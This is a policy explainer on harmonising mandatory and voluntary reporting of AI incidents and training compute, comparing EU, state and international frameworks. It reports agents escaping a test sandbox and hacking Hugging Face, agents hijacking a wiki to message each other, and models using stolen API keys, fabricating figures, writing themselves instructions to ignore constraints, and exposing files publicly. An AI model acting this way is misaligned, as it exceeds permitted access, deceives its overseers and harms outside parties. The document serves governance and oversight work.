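# Harmonising Mandatory AI Incident and Compute Reporting with Voluntary Frameworks

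## What AI developers report, and what it means to harmonise the rules

Companies that develop artificial intelligence can inform governments about their work through incident reports and compute reports. An incident report describes something that went wrong. In a compute report, a company discloses that it is training or has trained a very large model, and gives the model's size as an amount of calculation. Nearly all such reporting was voluntary until 2023. Since then, China, the European Union and several American states have made parts of it compulsory, while the voluntary schemes have continued. Each law and scheme has its own definitions, deadline and form. Harmonising them means making them compatible, so that a company can describe an event once and authorities can compare the reports they receive.

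A hacking test that went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026 is the usual example of how badly the rules fit together. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what happened. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could break into computers. Its researchers switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its own agents were behind it.

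Whether the hack had to be reported depends on the jurisdiction. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", but a state emergency services official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the EU's authorities, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the event reportable there. If the agents reached personal data, data protection law also applies, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) finds that in the UK and the EU it makes no difference that no human carried out the attack. The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. However, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business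 days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states have laws on leaked personal data, according to a September 2026 explainer from the broadcaster CNA.

Large AI developers face overlapping reporting duties even when no incident has occurred. From January 2027, a company with yearly revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must register with New York's financial regulator. It must also send recurring summaries of the risks from its own internal use of the model, currently due quarterly, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (Responsible AI Safety and Education). California already collects a summary on the same subject every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

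### What governments use the reports for

Governments want incident reports for two purposes that are hard to combine. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They separate safety learning, which means finding out what fails so that others can prevent it, from accountability, which means corrective action or penalties for whoever caused the harm. Few systems achieve both. A company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet about failures its competitors could learn from.

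A further reason to require reports in AI is that companies know far more about the technology than governments do, and mandatory reports narrow the gap. Arnold and Llerena put this reason first. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that a body of reports would give evaluators real behaviour to test for and insurers better evidence about which controls reduce risk.

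Compute reports are useful because developers can file them before anybody knows whether anything will go wrong. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run needs before starting it, but nobody can test what a model does until the model exists. In January 2024 the Biden administration prepared to make developers report their safety tests to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The executive order behind that requirement also covered planned training runs, but President Trump revoked the order a year later.

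The American state laws use a developer's compute, counted in operations, mostly to determine whether the incident rules apply to it. The two kinds of reporting therefore belong in one discussion, because if two states counted compute differently, the same company could owe incident reports to one and not the other, even under identical incident rules.

### The basic terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) presents this definition alongside the others now in use.

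Suppose a company tests a hacking agent in a sandbox that has a flaw. The flaw is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. If the agent finds the flaw and gets on to the internet, but an engineer cuts the connection before it touches anyone else's machine, that is a near miss, because it came close to causing harm but caused none. If the agent breaks into another company's servers and copies its passwords, that is an incident.

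Definitions of an AI incident vary. Wei and Heim include near misses, as does the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases. The OECD and the EU's AI Act require harm to have occurred. In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence", or SI, is now the administration's official term for AI). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed.

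Anthropic told one of its models to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August 2026 Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them. The episode is hard to class as an incident under the OECD's definition, but Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident.

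A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second, and after 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) the training compute is 10^26 operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the state counts the developer's later modifications as well as the original training. A model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations is therefore below the threshold, but it crosses it if its developer adds 5 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning.

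### Three degrees of harmonisation

The most thorough way to harmonise rules is to make them identical. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 come close, since all three define "critical safety incident" in the same words. A lawyer who has decided whether an event qualifies in California has therefore decided it for New York as well. But the deadlines still differ. California generally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, though both allow only 24 hours in the most urgent cases.

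A looser method is for governments to share common definitions, data fields and units, from which each writes its own rule. The OECD takes this approach. Its *AI Incidents* page calls for reporting that is consistent and interoperable worldwide, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission seeks to follow the OECD's framework wherever possible in its draft guidance on high-risk AI systems.

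The OECD and AI Act definitions are already similar. The OECD refers to "disruption" of critical infrastructure and harm to health, while the AI Act refers to "serious and irreversible disruption" and to death or serious harm. A form with separate fields for the type of harm and its severity would cover both definitions, and each recipient could apply its own cut-off. Similarly, a reported compute figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP can be checked against a threshold of 10^25 in one law and 10^26 in another, provided both laws count the same operations.

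Under equivalence, the rules stay different, but the law treats compliance with one as compliance with another. The EU does this to some extent among its own laws. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the EU's draft guidance accepts that one event can trigger duties under several EU laws, and points to provisions in the AI Act that limit overlap and reporting fatigue. Under the Act, some providers that already have an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Equivalence saves companies the most work for the least legislative effort. It is harder for authorities, because an office that gives up its own report has to trust another office to collect and share the information it needs.

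### Too little harmonisation and too much

The most obvious problem with leaving the rules as they are is duplicate work at a time when the people who understand an incident are still trying to stop it. The White House's AI task force has asked for clearer and less duplicative incident reporting, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but the request was part of recommendations about AI-driven cyberattacks on companies, not AI developers' own failures.

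A less visible problem is that nobody can compare the reports. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. Two authorities with different answers would publish different trends from the same events. Sidhu and colleagues are less concerned about differences in taxonomies, the categories analysts use to sort incidents after the fact. One taxonomy may sort by cause and another by type of harm, and a database can use both. But somebody eventually has to reconcile the definitions, because they determine what a company must do.

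Some events don't clearly fall under any rule. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the EU's code of practice sets separate reporting deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, but in this case nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated damage. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm powered by AI models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias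 and Zhang, 2026) raises the concern that such an attack might involve no company to which the frontier laws apply.

Harmonisation would not by itself close such gaps, and it can spread them. Under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share, three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth requires that the model deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face hack meets this test, and the same doubt applies in all three states. Europe, whose rules are worded differently, received a report. Some variation between regimes can therefore help catch incidents that a shared definition would miss.

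The history of that shared definition also shows a risk of common rules. An official California Assembly bill analysis lists the concessions made as SB 53 moved through the legislature, including the narrowing of some incident categories to events that result in harm. As a result, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York then replaced its own earlier definition with California's. California's compromise is now the rule in three states, and correcting it everywhere would require changes in all three. Ziosi (2026) argues more broadly in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in applying its law have consequences well outside the state.

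Arnold and Llerena propose giving agencies a narrow power to refine the scope of reporting, since the events worth knowing about will change. This would make the rules less rigid, but it would also let the agencies' requirements diverge again. Shared fields and units avoid more of these problems, because agencies can agree on how to record a date, a type of harm or a number of operations without negotiating what triggers a report. However, they save companies less work, because a company still has to file each form even if the forms are similar.

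### The main instruments by date

- By 2021, voluntary: the AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near harm.
- August 2023, binding: China requires generative AI services to report illegal content to the government.
- 2023, voluntary: the OECD starts its AI Incidents Monitor, which tracks press reports.
- January 2024, binding until January 2025: the United States uses the Defense Production Act to obtain developers' safety test results.
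- 2024, binding in stages: the EU adopts the AI Act. Article 73 covers serious incidents with high-risk systems. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models and demands reports "without undue delay", a phrase that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes in full context.
- 2025, voluntary: the OECD publishes its common reporting framework, and the EU its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
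- November 2025: the European Commission issues a reporting template for Article 55.
- January 2026, binding: California's SB 53 takes effect.
- 2026, binding: Illinois has SB 315, with yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, as summarised by Tam, in *United States*.
- September 2026, voluntary: AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
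- 4 October 2026: President Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to make recommendations. Its head wants a process for incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.
- 16 October 2026, voluntary: NIST, NSA and CISA publish their key practices.
- 10 November 2026, planned: Australia announces mandatory incident notification, with thresholds still open, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes.
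- 1 January 2027, binding: New York's RAISE Act takes effect.
- Pending: several bills in Congress, and the national standards for developers' incident reports that the task force discussed on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

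## The voluntary frameworks already in use

A legislator who wants reporting rules compatible with those of other countries can borrow from several voluntary frameworks. The OECD has written definitions and a form, and the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, has a questionnaire on risk management. Three US agencies have defined what it means for an AI agent to escape its operator's control, and OpenAI has set out how it will publish its models' failures. These frameworks have different purposes, so one may cover an event in detail while another leaves it out.

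### The OECD's definitions and reporting form

The OECD defined an AI incident in May 2024, according to *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on its website. An event that has caused no harm is an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Hazards therefore include both an escape from a test sandbox that an engineer stops partway and the flaw that made the escape possible. The OECD's severity levels do not include a separate level for near misses.

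Both definitions are very broad, covering indirect harm and counting breaches of the laws that protect intellectual property and labour rights as harm. Under a literal reading, training a model on pirated books is an AI incident. This breadth suits an organisation that wants to collect as much information as it can, but a law with penalties for late reports needs a narrower definition, so the legal definitions add their own cut-offs.

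Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) later drew up the form for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, working with an expert group whose co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and a Slovenian research institute. They argued that agreeing on a format before countries build their reporting systems costs less than aligning the systems afterwards.

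They started from four existing collections:

- the OECD's 2022 scheme for classifying AI systems
- the AI Incident Database
- an OECD portal that gathers product recalls from 47 jurisdictions
- the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor

Perset and colleagues found 88 criteria in the four collections, meaning pieces of information that describe an AI system, an incident or a faulty product. They kept 29 for the form. They chose ten because these appear in at least three of the collections, such as the country where the incident happened and the people it affected. They added the other 19, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was, because they judged the information essential and the first ten did not supply it.

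The final form leaves out most of the proposed technical criteria. It keeps nine of the 14 candidate criteria on basic facts, such as the title and date, but only three of the 15 on the AI model and one of the ten on training data. Someone unfamiliar with the system can therefore fill in the form, but an engineer will not learn much from it about why the system failed.

Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

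- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident (for example as a direct cause, as a contributing factor or through misuse)
- who is submitting the report, including their relation to the incident
- supporting material
- severity, on a list that runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster
- the type of harm, such as physical, psychological, economic or environmental harm, or harm to human rights

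The 22 optional criteria include the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. Others cover the number of deaths or the financial loss, the industry, any link to critical infrastructure, and how widely the system was used. A few technical criteria cover whether the training data or the model played a part, whether several AI systems interacted, and how much the system could do without human approval. A reporter can also describe the steps taken in response and how to reproduce the incident. Many of the fields are menus or checkboxes, which makes the answers easier to compare than free text.

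A valid report need not name the AI system or give a date, because Perset and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to report. The OECD's article describes a woman who lost 830,000 euros to swindlers who posed as the actor Brad Pitt using AI-generated images and videos. She could describe the fraud and her loss, but she probably could not say which software made the videos. A law aimed at developers can ask for more, since a developer knows which of its models was involved. Perset and colleagues expect such changes, and mention that those who build other reporting interfaces may want to make further criteria mandatory.

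The form fits some events badly, such as the Hugging Face hack. It has a place for the agents' high autonomy and their interaction with each other. But its options for how widely a system is in use run from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment", and none covers agents under test, which are not in use at all. It also has no field for the model's training compute or for researchers having switched off the usual safeguards. OpenAI could put all this under "additional information", but another developer would phrase the same facts differently, which common fields are meant to prevent.

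At the time of publication, nobody could file the form with the OECD, though the OECD planned to accept submissions later. Its AI Incidents Monitor collected incidents from news reports, so it missed those that stayed inside a company. The monitor also recorded severity differently from the form, mostly by physical harm, with categories such as hazard, injury and death. Perset and colleagues therefore called for the OECD to align the monitor with the form.

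The framework leaves each country to decide most of what a reporting law needs, including the deadline, the recipient and which events must be reported. One country could adopt all 29 criteria and require reports only of deaths, while its neighbour adopted the same criteria and required reports of every hazard. Their reports would look alike, but their totals would not be comparable.

### The G7 questionnaire on risk management

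The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the G7, which covers companies' general practices instead of single events. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 under Japan's presidency and which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. To help show who follows the code, the G7 and the OECD designed a questionnaire in 2024, under Italy's presidency. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists its subjects: how a company identifies risks, secures its information, governs itself, informs the public, marks AI-generated content, researches safety and advances human and global interests.

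The questionnaire covers incident reporting as one of the developer's practices. A developer can explain in its answers who reviews incidents and when it tells the authorities, but it would not use the questionnaire to report a particular incident, such as an agent's escape.

Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in the pilot. The first round had a deadline of 15 April 2025, and the companies that pledged to join included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, along with the Japanese firms Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. The OECD publishes the reports on a dedicated website and encourages companies to update them every year. In September 2025 it published a working paper on the responses.

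Every company gets the same questions, so outsiders can set the answers side by side, but the answers may not be comparable. Asked how it tests for dangerous capabilities, one company may describe its methods and results while another says only that it takes testing seriously. The OECD lists participants under a Hiroshima Process brand but stresses that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, so readers have to find another way to check whether a company does what it describes.

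The G7 questionnaire could still help with the recurring summaries on internal use that California and New York want from large developers. A company that has already described its risk assessment for the G7 could reuse part of the text if the states asked for it in similar words. It could not reuse all of it, because the state summaries cover a narrower subject and go to an authority more often than the G7 reports, which are public and roughly yearly.

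Perset and colleagues made a similar point about the OECD's own work. They thought more organisations would adopt the incident form if the OECD worked out how it lines up with the Hiroshima questionnaire. When they wrote this, the OECD was responsible for both reporting instruments but had not yet mapped one to the other.

### The US Key Practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in October 2026, the last three of which deal with reporting. The definitions at the start may be more useful to anyone drafting a law, because the agencies based them on loss of control and left out harm.

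A control incident requires significant, uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits, and those limits can be implicit. If an agent rents extra servers with the company's credit card, that could count even if the operator never thought to forbid it.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A single event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

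A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If an agent escapes from its sandbox and an engineer cuts the connection before any harm occurs, the usual harm-based system records a near miss. The three agencies would count the escape as a control incident because the agent broke through a limit. They would count a near miss if, for example, the agent found the flaw but a monitor stopped it from getting through. If one state used the harm-based definition and another used the agencies' definition, their near-miss figures would cover different events.

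The word "uninstructed" excludes attacks, because an agent's action counts as instructed whether its operator or an adversary ordered it. The agencies' examples of adversarial instruction are prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads, and a backdoor deliberately planted in a model. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a customer's files to a stranger, the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. Under the OECD's definition, the event can still be an AI incident if it harms the customer.

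The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That distinction is sensible for research, since an agent that obeys the wrong person needs a different remedy from one that ignores its operator. It is less convenient as a trigger for a legal duty, because in the first hours after an event a company may see only that an agent did something strange. Finding out whether somebody planted a command may take days of reading logs, and a deadline that depends on the answer could pass before anyone knows it applied. A law could avoid this by requiring a first notice in either case and leaving the classification to a later report.

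The agencies did not supply a severity scale. They use the word "significant" without saying how to measure it, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. They advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring, so two laboratories that follow this advice can score the same event differently or disagree about whether it is an incident.

The three reporting practices differ in whom they concern.

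A company should first notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those who were not the final target, such as a small firm whose server an agent took over to reach a bank. The company should also share timelines and transcripts with the people dealing with the intrusion, and pass on lessons to others in the supply chain, such as firms that run evaluations.

For reporting to governments, the agencies put legal duties first, including reports of cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They then ask companies to volunteer information about control incidents and near misses to a specialised office at NIST and another at the NSA. The National Law Review adds that these voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. Cyber reports seldom cover this, so the voluntary report would supplement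 the compulsory one but could not replace it.

The last practice concerns the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should share details where appropriate and as early as feasible. That wording lets companies decide for themselves what is appropriate and feasible.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA emphasised agents that are not yet on the market and have reduced safeguards, which the OECD's form handles worst. But the agencies offer no form of their own. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that recommendations from a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants included common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. NIST published them in November,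 a few weeks after the Key Practices.

Although the document is voluntary and expressly not legal guidance, the National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expects its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The Review also notes that the agencies do not address legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, and it advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. That advice may be sound for the company, but it could also reduce what reaches the two offices, since companies will hesitate to volunteer facts that emerge in a privileged investigation.

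### What developers publish on their own

OpenAI introduced its own scheme on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Earlier that month, Reuters had revealed that OpenAI officials knew about the agents' takeover of the German wiki and chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for events that fall short of a security breach.

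The scheme covers misalignment, which OpenAI defines as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This is broader than a control incident because it includes a model hiding a mistake from its user, even if the model never escapes containment.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour. Safety and alignment staff then look into what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. They put each case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying third parties, have no fixed timetable.

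The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the Hugging Face hack would have gone on the slow track. The scheme is therefore fastest for cases that matter least to outsiders, and has no deadline for an attack on another company. The lack of a deadline is understandable, because such attacks take longer to investigate and publishing too early could help other attackers. But governments want a deadline for these cases, so a voluntary scheme of this design cannot replace a legal duty.

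OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to disregard its normal constraints, putting them in the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Neither the operator nor an attacker wrote those instructions, so the three US agencies would presumably regard whatever the model did next as uninstructed. In another case, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model searched for exposed API keys (codes that give access to online services) and, without permission, used them to try to look up earnings figures. When that failed, it made the figures up.

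In one case, a model had used a short program to find the names of some large lakes. When asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date of discovery as 25 May 2026, and OpenAI published the case on 16 September. OpenAI therefore took about seven months to notice the behaviour and almost four more to publish it. The new targets address the delay in publishing, but no reporting deadline that starts at discovery, voluntary or legal, shortens the time it takes to notice the behaviour.

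Each published report includes what happened, any harm and how the misalignment came to light. OpenAI says it will publish even before it has fully fixed the behaviour. It also warns that the six reports are not a complete account of known cases and do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. Outside researchers can learn from them what kinds of failure are possible, but cannot calculate a rate or tell whether the problem is getting better. Any employee can ask for publication, but OpenAI's own staff decide. The wiki episode shows the risk of letting a company decide whether to disclose something that would embarrass it.

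Other developers have no shared standard to follow either. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported on unintended actions by their models, but the Indian Express notes that these accounts came months after the events. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no common framework and hopes its own will be a first step. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on a way to report such cases to the US government.

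Developers can also inform one another privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, was on the agenda of NIST's May workshop for its information sharing. NIST's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange in several directions for collective learning, from incident reporting, which is formal notification to a government body about a qualifying event. A developer that discovers a new way for agents to escape can warn its competitors through an exchange without first deciding whether the event meets a legal definition. However, a regulator cannot treat such an exchange as a record of incidents, because developers do not have to include any particular event.

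### Which parts a legislator could use

One of OpenAI's six cases shows how the definitions differ. In April 2026, OpenAI gave a group of agents a workbook to complete together, using only local files. The agents had trouble passing files to one another, so one uploaded the files to a public website and sent the others a link. This is misalignment under OpenAI's scheme. It is a control incident under the Key Practices if the upload counts as significant. Under the OECD's definitions it is at most a hazard, unless exposing the files harmed somebody.

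The frameworks can still be combined. A legislator could take the trigger from the Key Practices and most of the fields from the OECD, then add a few fields for the limit that the agent broke, the stage of development and any safeguards that were off at the time. Other countries could then read the report even if their own laws have a different trigger.

Severity scales are harder to adopt from the voluntary frameworks. The OECD's levels rise with the harm, so an agent that briefly reaches the internet and a large group of agents that secretly cooperate for weeks would both be hazards as long as nobody was hurt. OpenAI's three tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need rather than by severity. Until someone produces a scale for loss of control, a law can either list the events that count or leave the judgement to the company.

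| Framework | Definition | Form | Severity scale | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions and common reporting framework | Incident (harm) and hazard (plausible harm) | 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory | Five levels, from hazard to disaster | AI Incidents Monitor, based on news reports, with open submissions planned |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | None for single events, since it covers company practices | Questionnaire on risk management, with yearly updates encouraged | None | Public OECD website |
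| US Key Practices | Control incident and control near miss (breach of the operator's limits) | None, only advice on what to include | None yet; each organisation sets its own | Affected parties, offices at NIST and the NSA, and the public |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Misalignment (departure from goals, instructions or safety constraints) | Set contents for each report | None; three tracks by the investigation needed | OpenAI's own publications |

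## Which events the law requires to be reported

The binding laws are narrower than the voluntary frameworks, and most of their reporting triggers apply only after someone has been harmed. Four concern AI developers directly: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They contain only two definitions of a reportable incident, because New York and Illinois followed California's. By the end of November 2026, companies had disclosed several cases of agents breaking into other organisations' systems, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that none clearly met the definition the three states share.

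### Two definitions for four laws

In the EU, a provider (the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market) has to report a "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
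- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination
- serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of the listed results is enough to meet the definition, and their order is not a ranking, as the commentary *AI Act Incident Notification* points out. Sidhu and colleagues observe that neither the Act nor the state laws define "incident" on its own, so a company has to work out for itself whether a strange but harmless-looking output is the start of one.

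The Act uses the definition in two reporting requirements. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, meaning systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or as safety parts of regulated products such as lifts. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and are powerful enough for their failures to affect the EU as a whole.

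California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authorisation, by viewing, changing or copying them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

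*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts the law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion.

Gomez and colleagues also quote a wider version of the first category that includes property damage as well as death and injury. They cite section 1107, part of SB 53's whistleblower provisions in the Labor Code, but the developers' duties are in the Business and Professions Code. The narrower wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote is therefore the safer guide to what a company must report to the state.

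New York's earlier definition, which California's replaced, was narrower in another way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Fischer and Presta describe the Illinois definition as essentially the same as California's, and say that the New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the start of 2027. The points below about California's wording therefore also apply to New York and Illinois, unless a court or agency there reads it differently.

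### Which systems the rules cover

Whether Article 73 applies depends on what a system is used for. A small program that sorts job applications can be high-risk, while a far more powerful chatbot used to write poems is not. The American state laws apply based on how much compute was used to train the model, and Article 55 also covers only the most powerful models. A company that trains a frontier model and sells it in Europe will usually have to consider both Article 55 and the state laws, while a company that makes hospital software may have to consider only Article 73.

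Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers outside the EU if they place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives the Act as amended. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, may therefore have to file a report in Brussels about something its agents did in the United States.

Article 55 binds providers of AI *models*, but the definition it relies on describes a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product around it, with its interface, tools and permissions. A developer that runs its own agents provides both. But if a bank builds a customer service assistant on another company's model and the assistant causes harm, the bank may know about it for weeks before the model's developer does. Gomez and colleagues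 find the same problem with the most dangerous events, because a developer may notice that its model helped someone with a weapon but cannot see what that person did next.

### How much harm the laws require

California's SB 53 covers any bodily injury caused by a stolen model or a loss of control. The EU AI Act covers injuries from almost any cause, but only if the harm to health is serious.

If a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's wrist, the developer must report it in California as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. In Europe, whether it must be reported depends on whether a broken wrist counts as serious harm. If the same model, working as a chatbot, gives a user wrong medical advice and the user dies, the case looks reportable in Europe because the malfunction led to a death, perhaps indirectly. In California, the case involves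 no loss of control, and one death is far below the 50-death threshold.

Under the AI Act, harm to property must be reported if it is "serious", but the Act gives no figure. SB 53 counts property damage only through its definition of catastrophic risk, which starts above $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users but falls below both of California's thresholds. The EU's looser wording may cover this case, but a company will have trouble knowing in advance. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as undefined or vague.

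The vaguest of the EU's four categories of reportable incident is the breach of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues write that, to use it as a trigger for reporting, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would breach each one, and define those breaches in terms it can observe in its own data. They do not think developers can do this in practice. It is also the only category that can apply before anybody has suffered a tangible harm, so the category that would give the earliest warning is the hardest to use.

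California's fourth category, deception, provides early warning. Gomez and colleagues consider it the only trigger in either law that clearly applies even when no harm has been confirmed.

Both laws also focus on single events. At its peak, xAI's Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, according to the figures Gomez and colleagues use. A regulator that scored each image separately might rate each one as moderate harm, even though the total harm is plainly severe. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add up related computer failures with the same cause, but neither AI law has a similar requirement.

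Gomez and colleagues tested their own escalation procedure on ten incidents, some real and some constructed, and it flagged five for international action. The test gives little evidence of how often companies would report under the two laws. The study bases its criticism of those laws on their wording, which is enough to judge what the wording covers.

### Testing and internal use

TNW points out that Article 55's duties begin once a model is on the market. A developer that has never released a general-purpose model in the EU therefore has no duty to report under that article, however badly a test goes. The Act's exemption for research and testing supports this reading.

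SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident refers to a frontier model, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The law also requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from internal use. If a model injured an engineer during a test, the injury could be a critical safety incident on the day it happened.

The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behaviour", meaning deception of the developer. Researchers who pressure a model to lie so that they can study how it lies need not report the lie, but the exclusion does not obviously cover a model that falsifies its records while being tested for something else. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of safety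 evaluation that OpenAI was running when its agents escaped.

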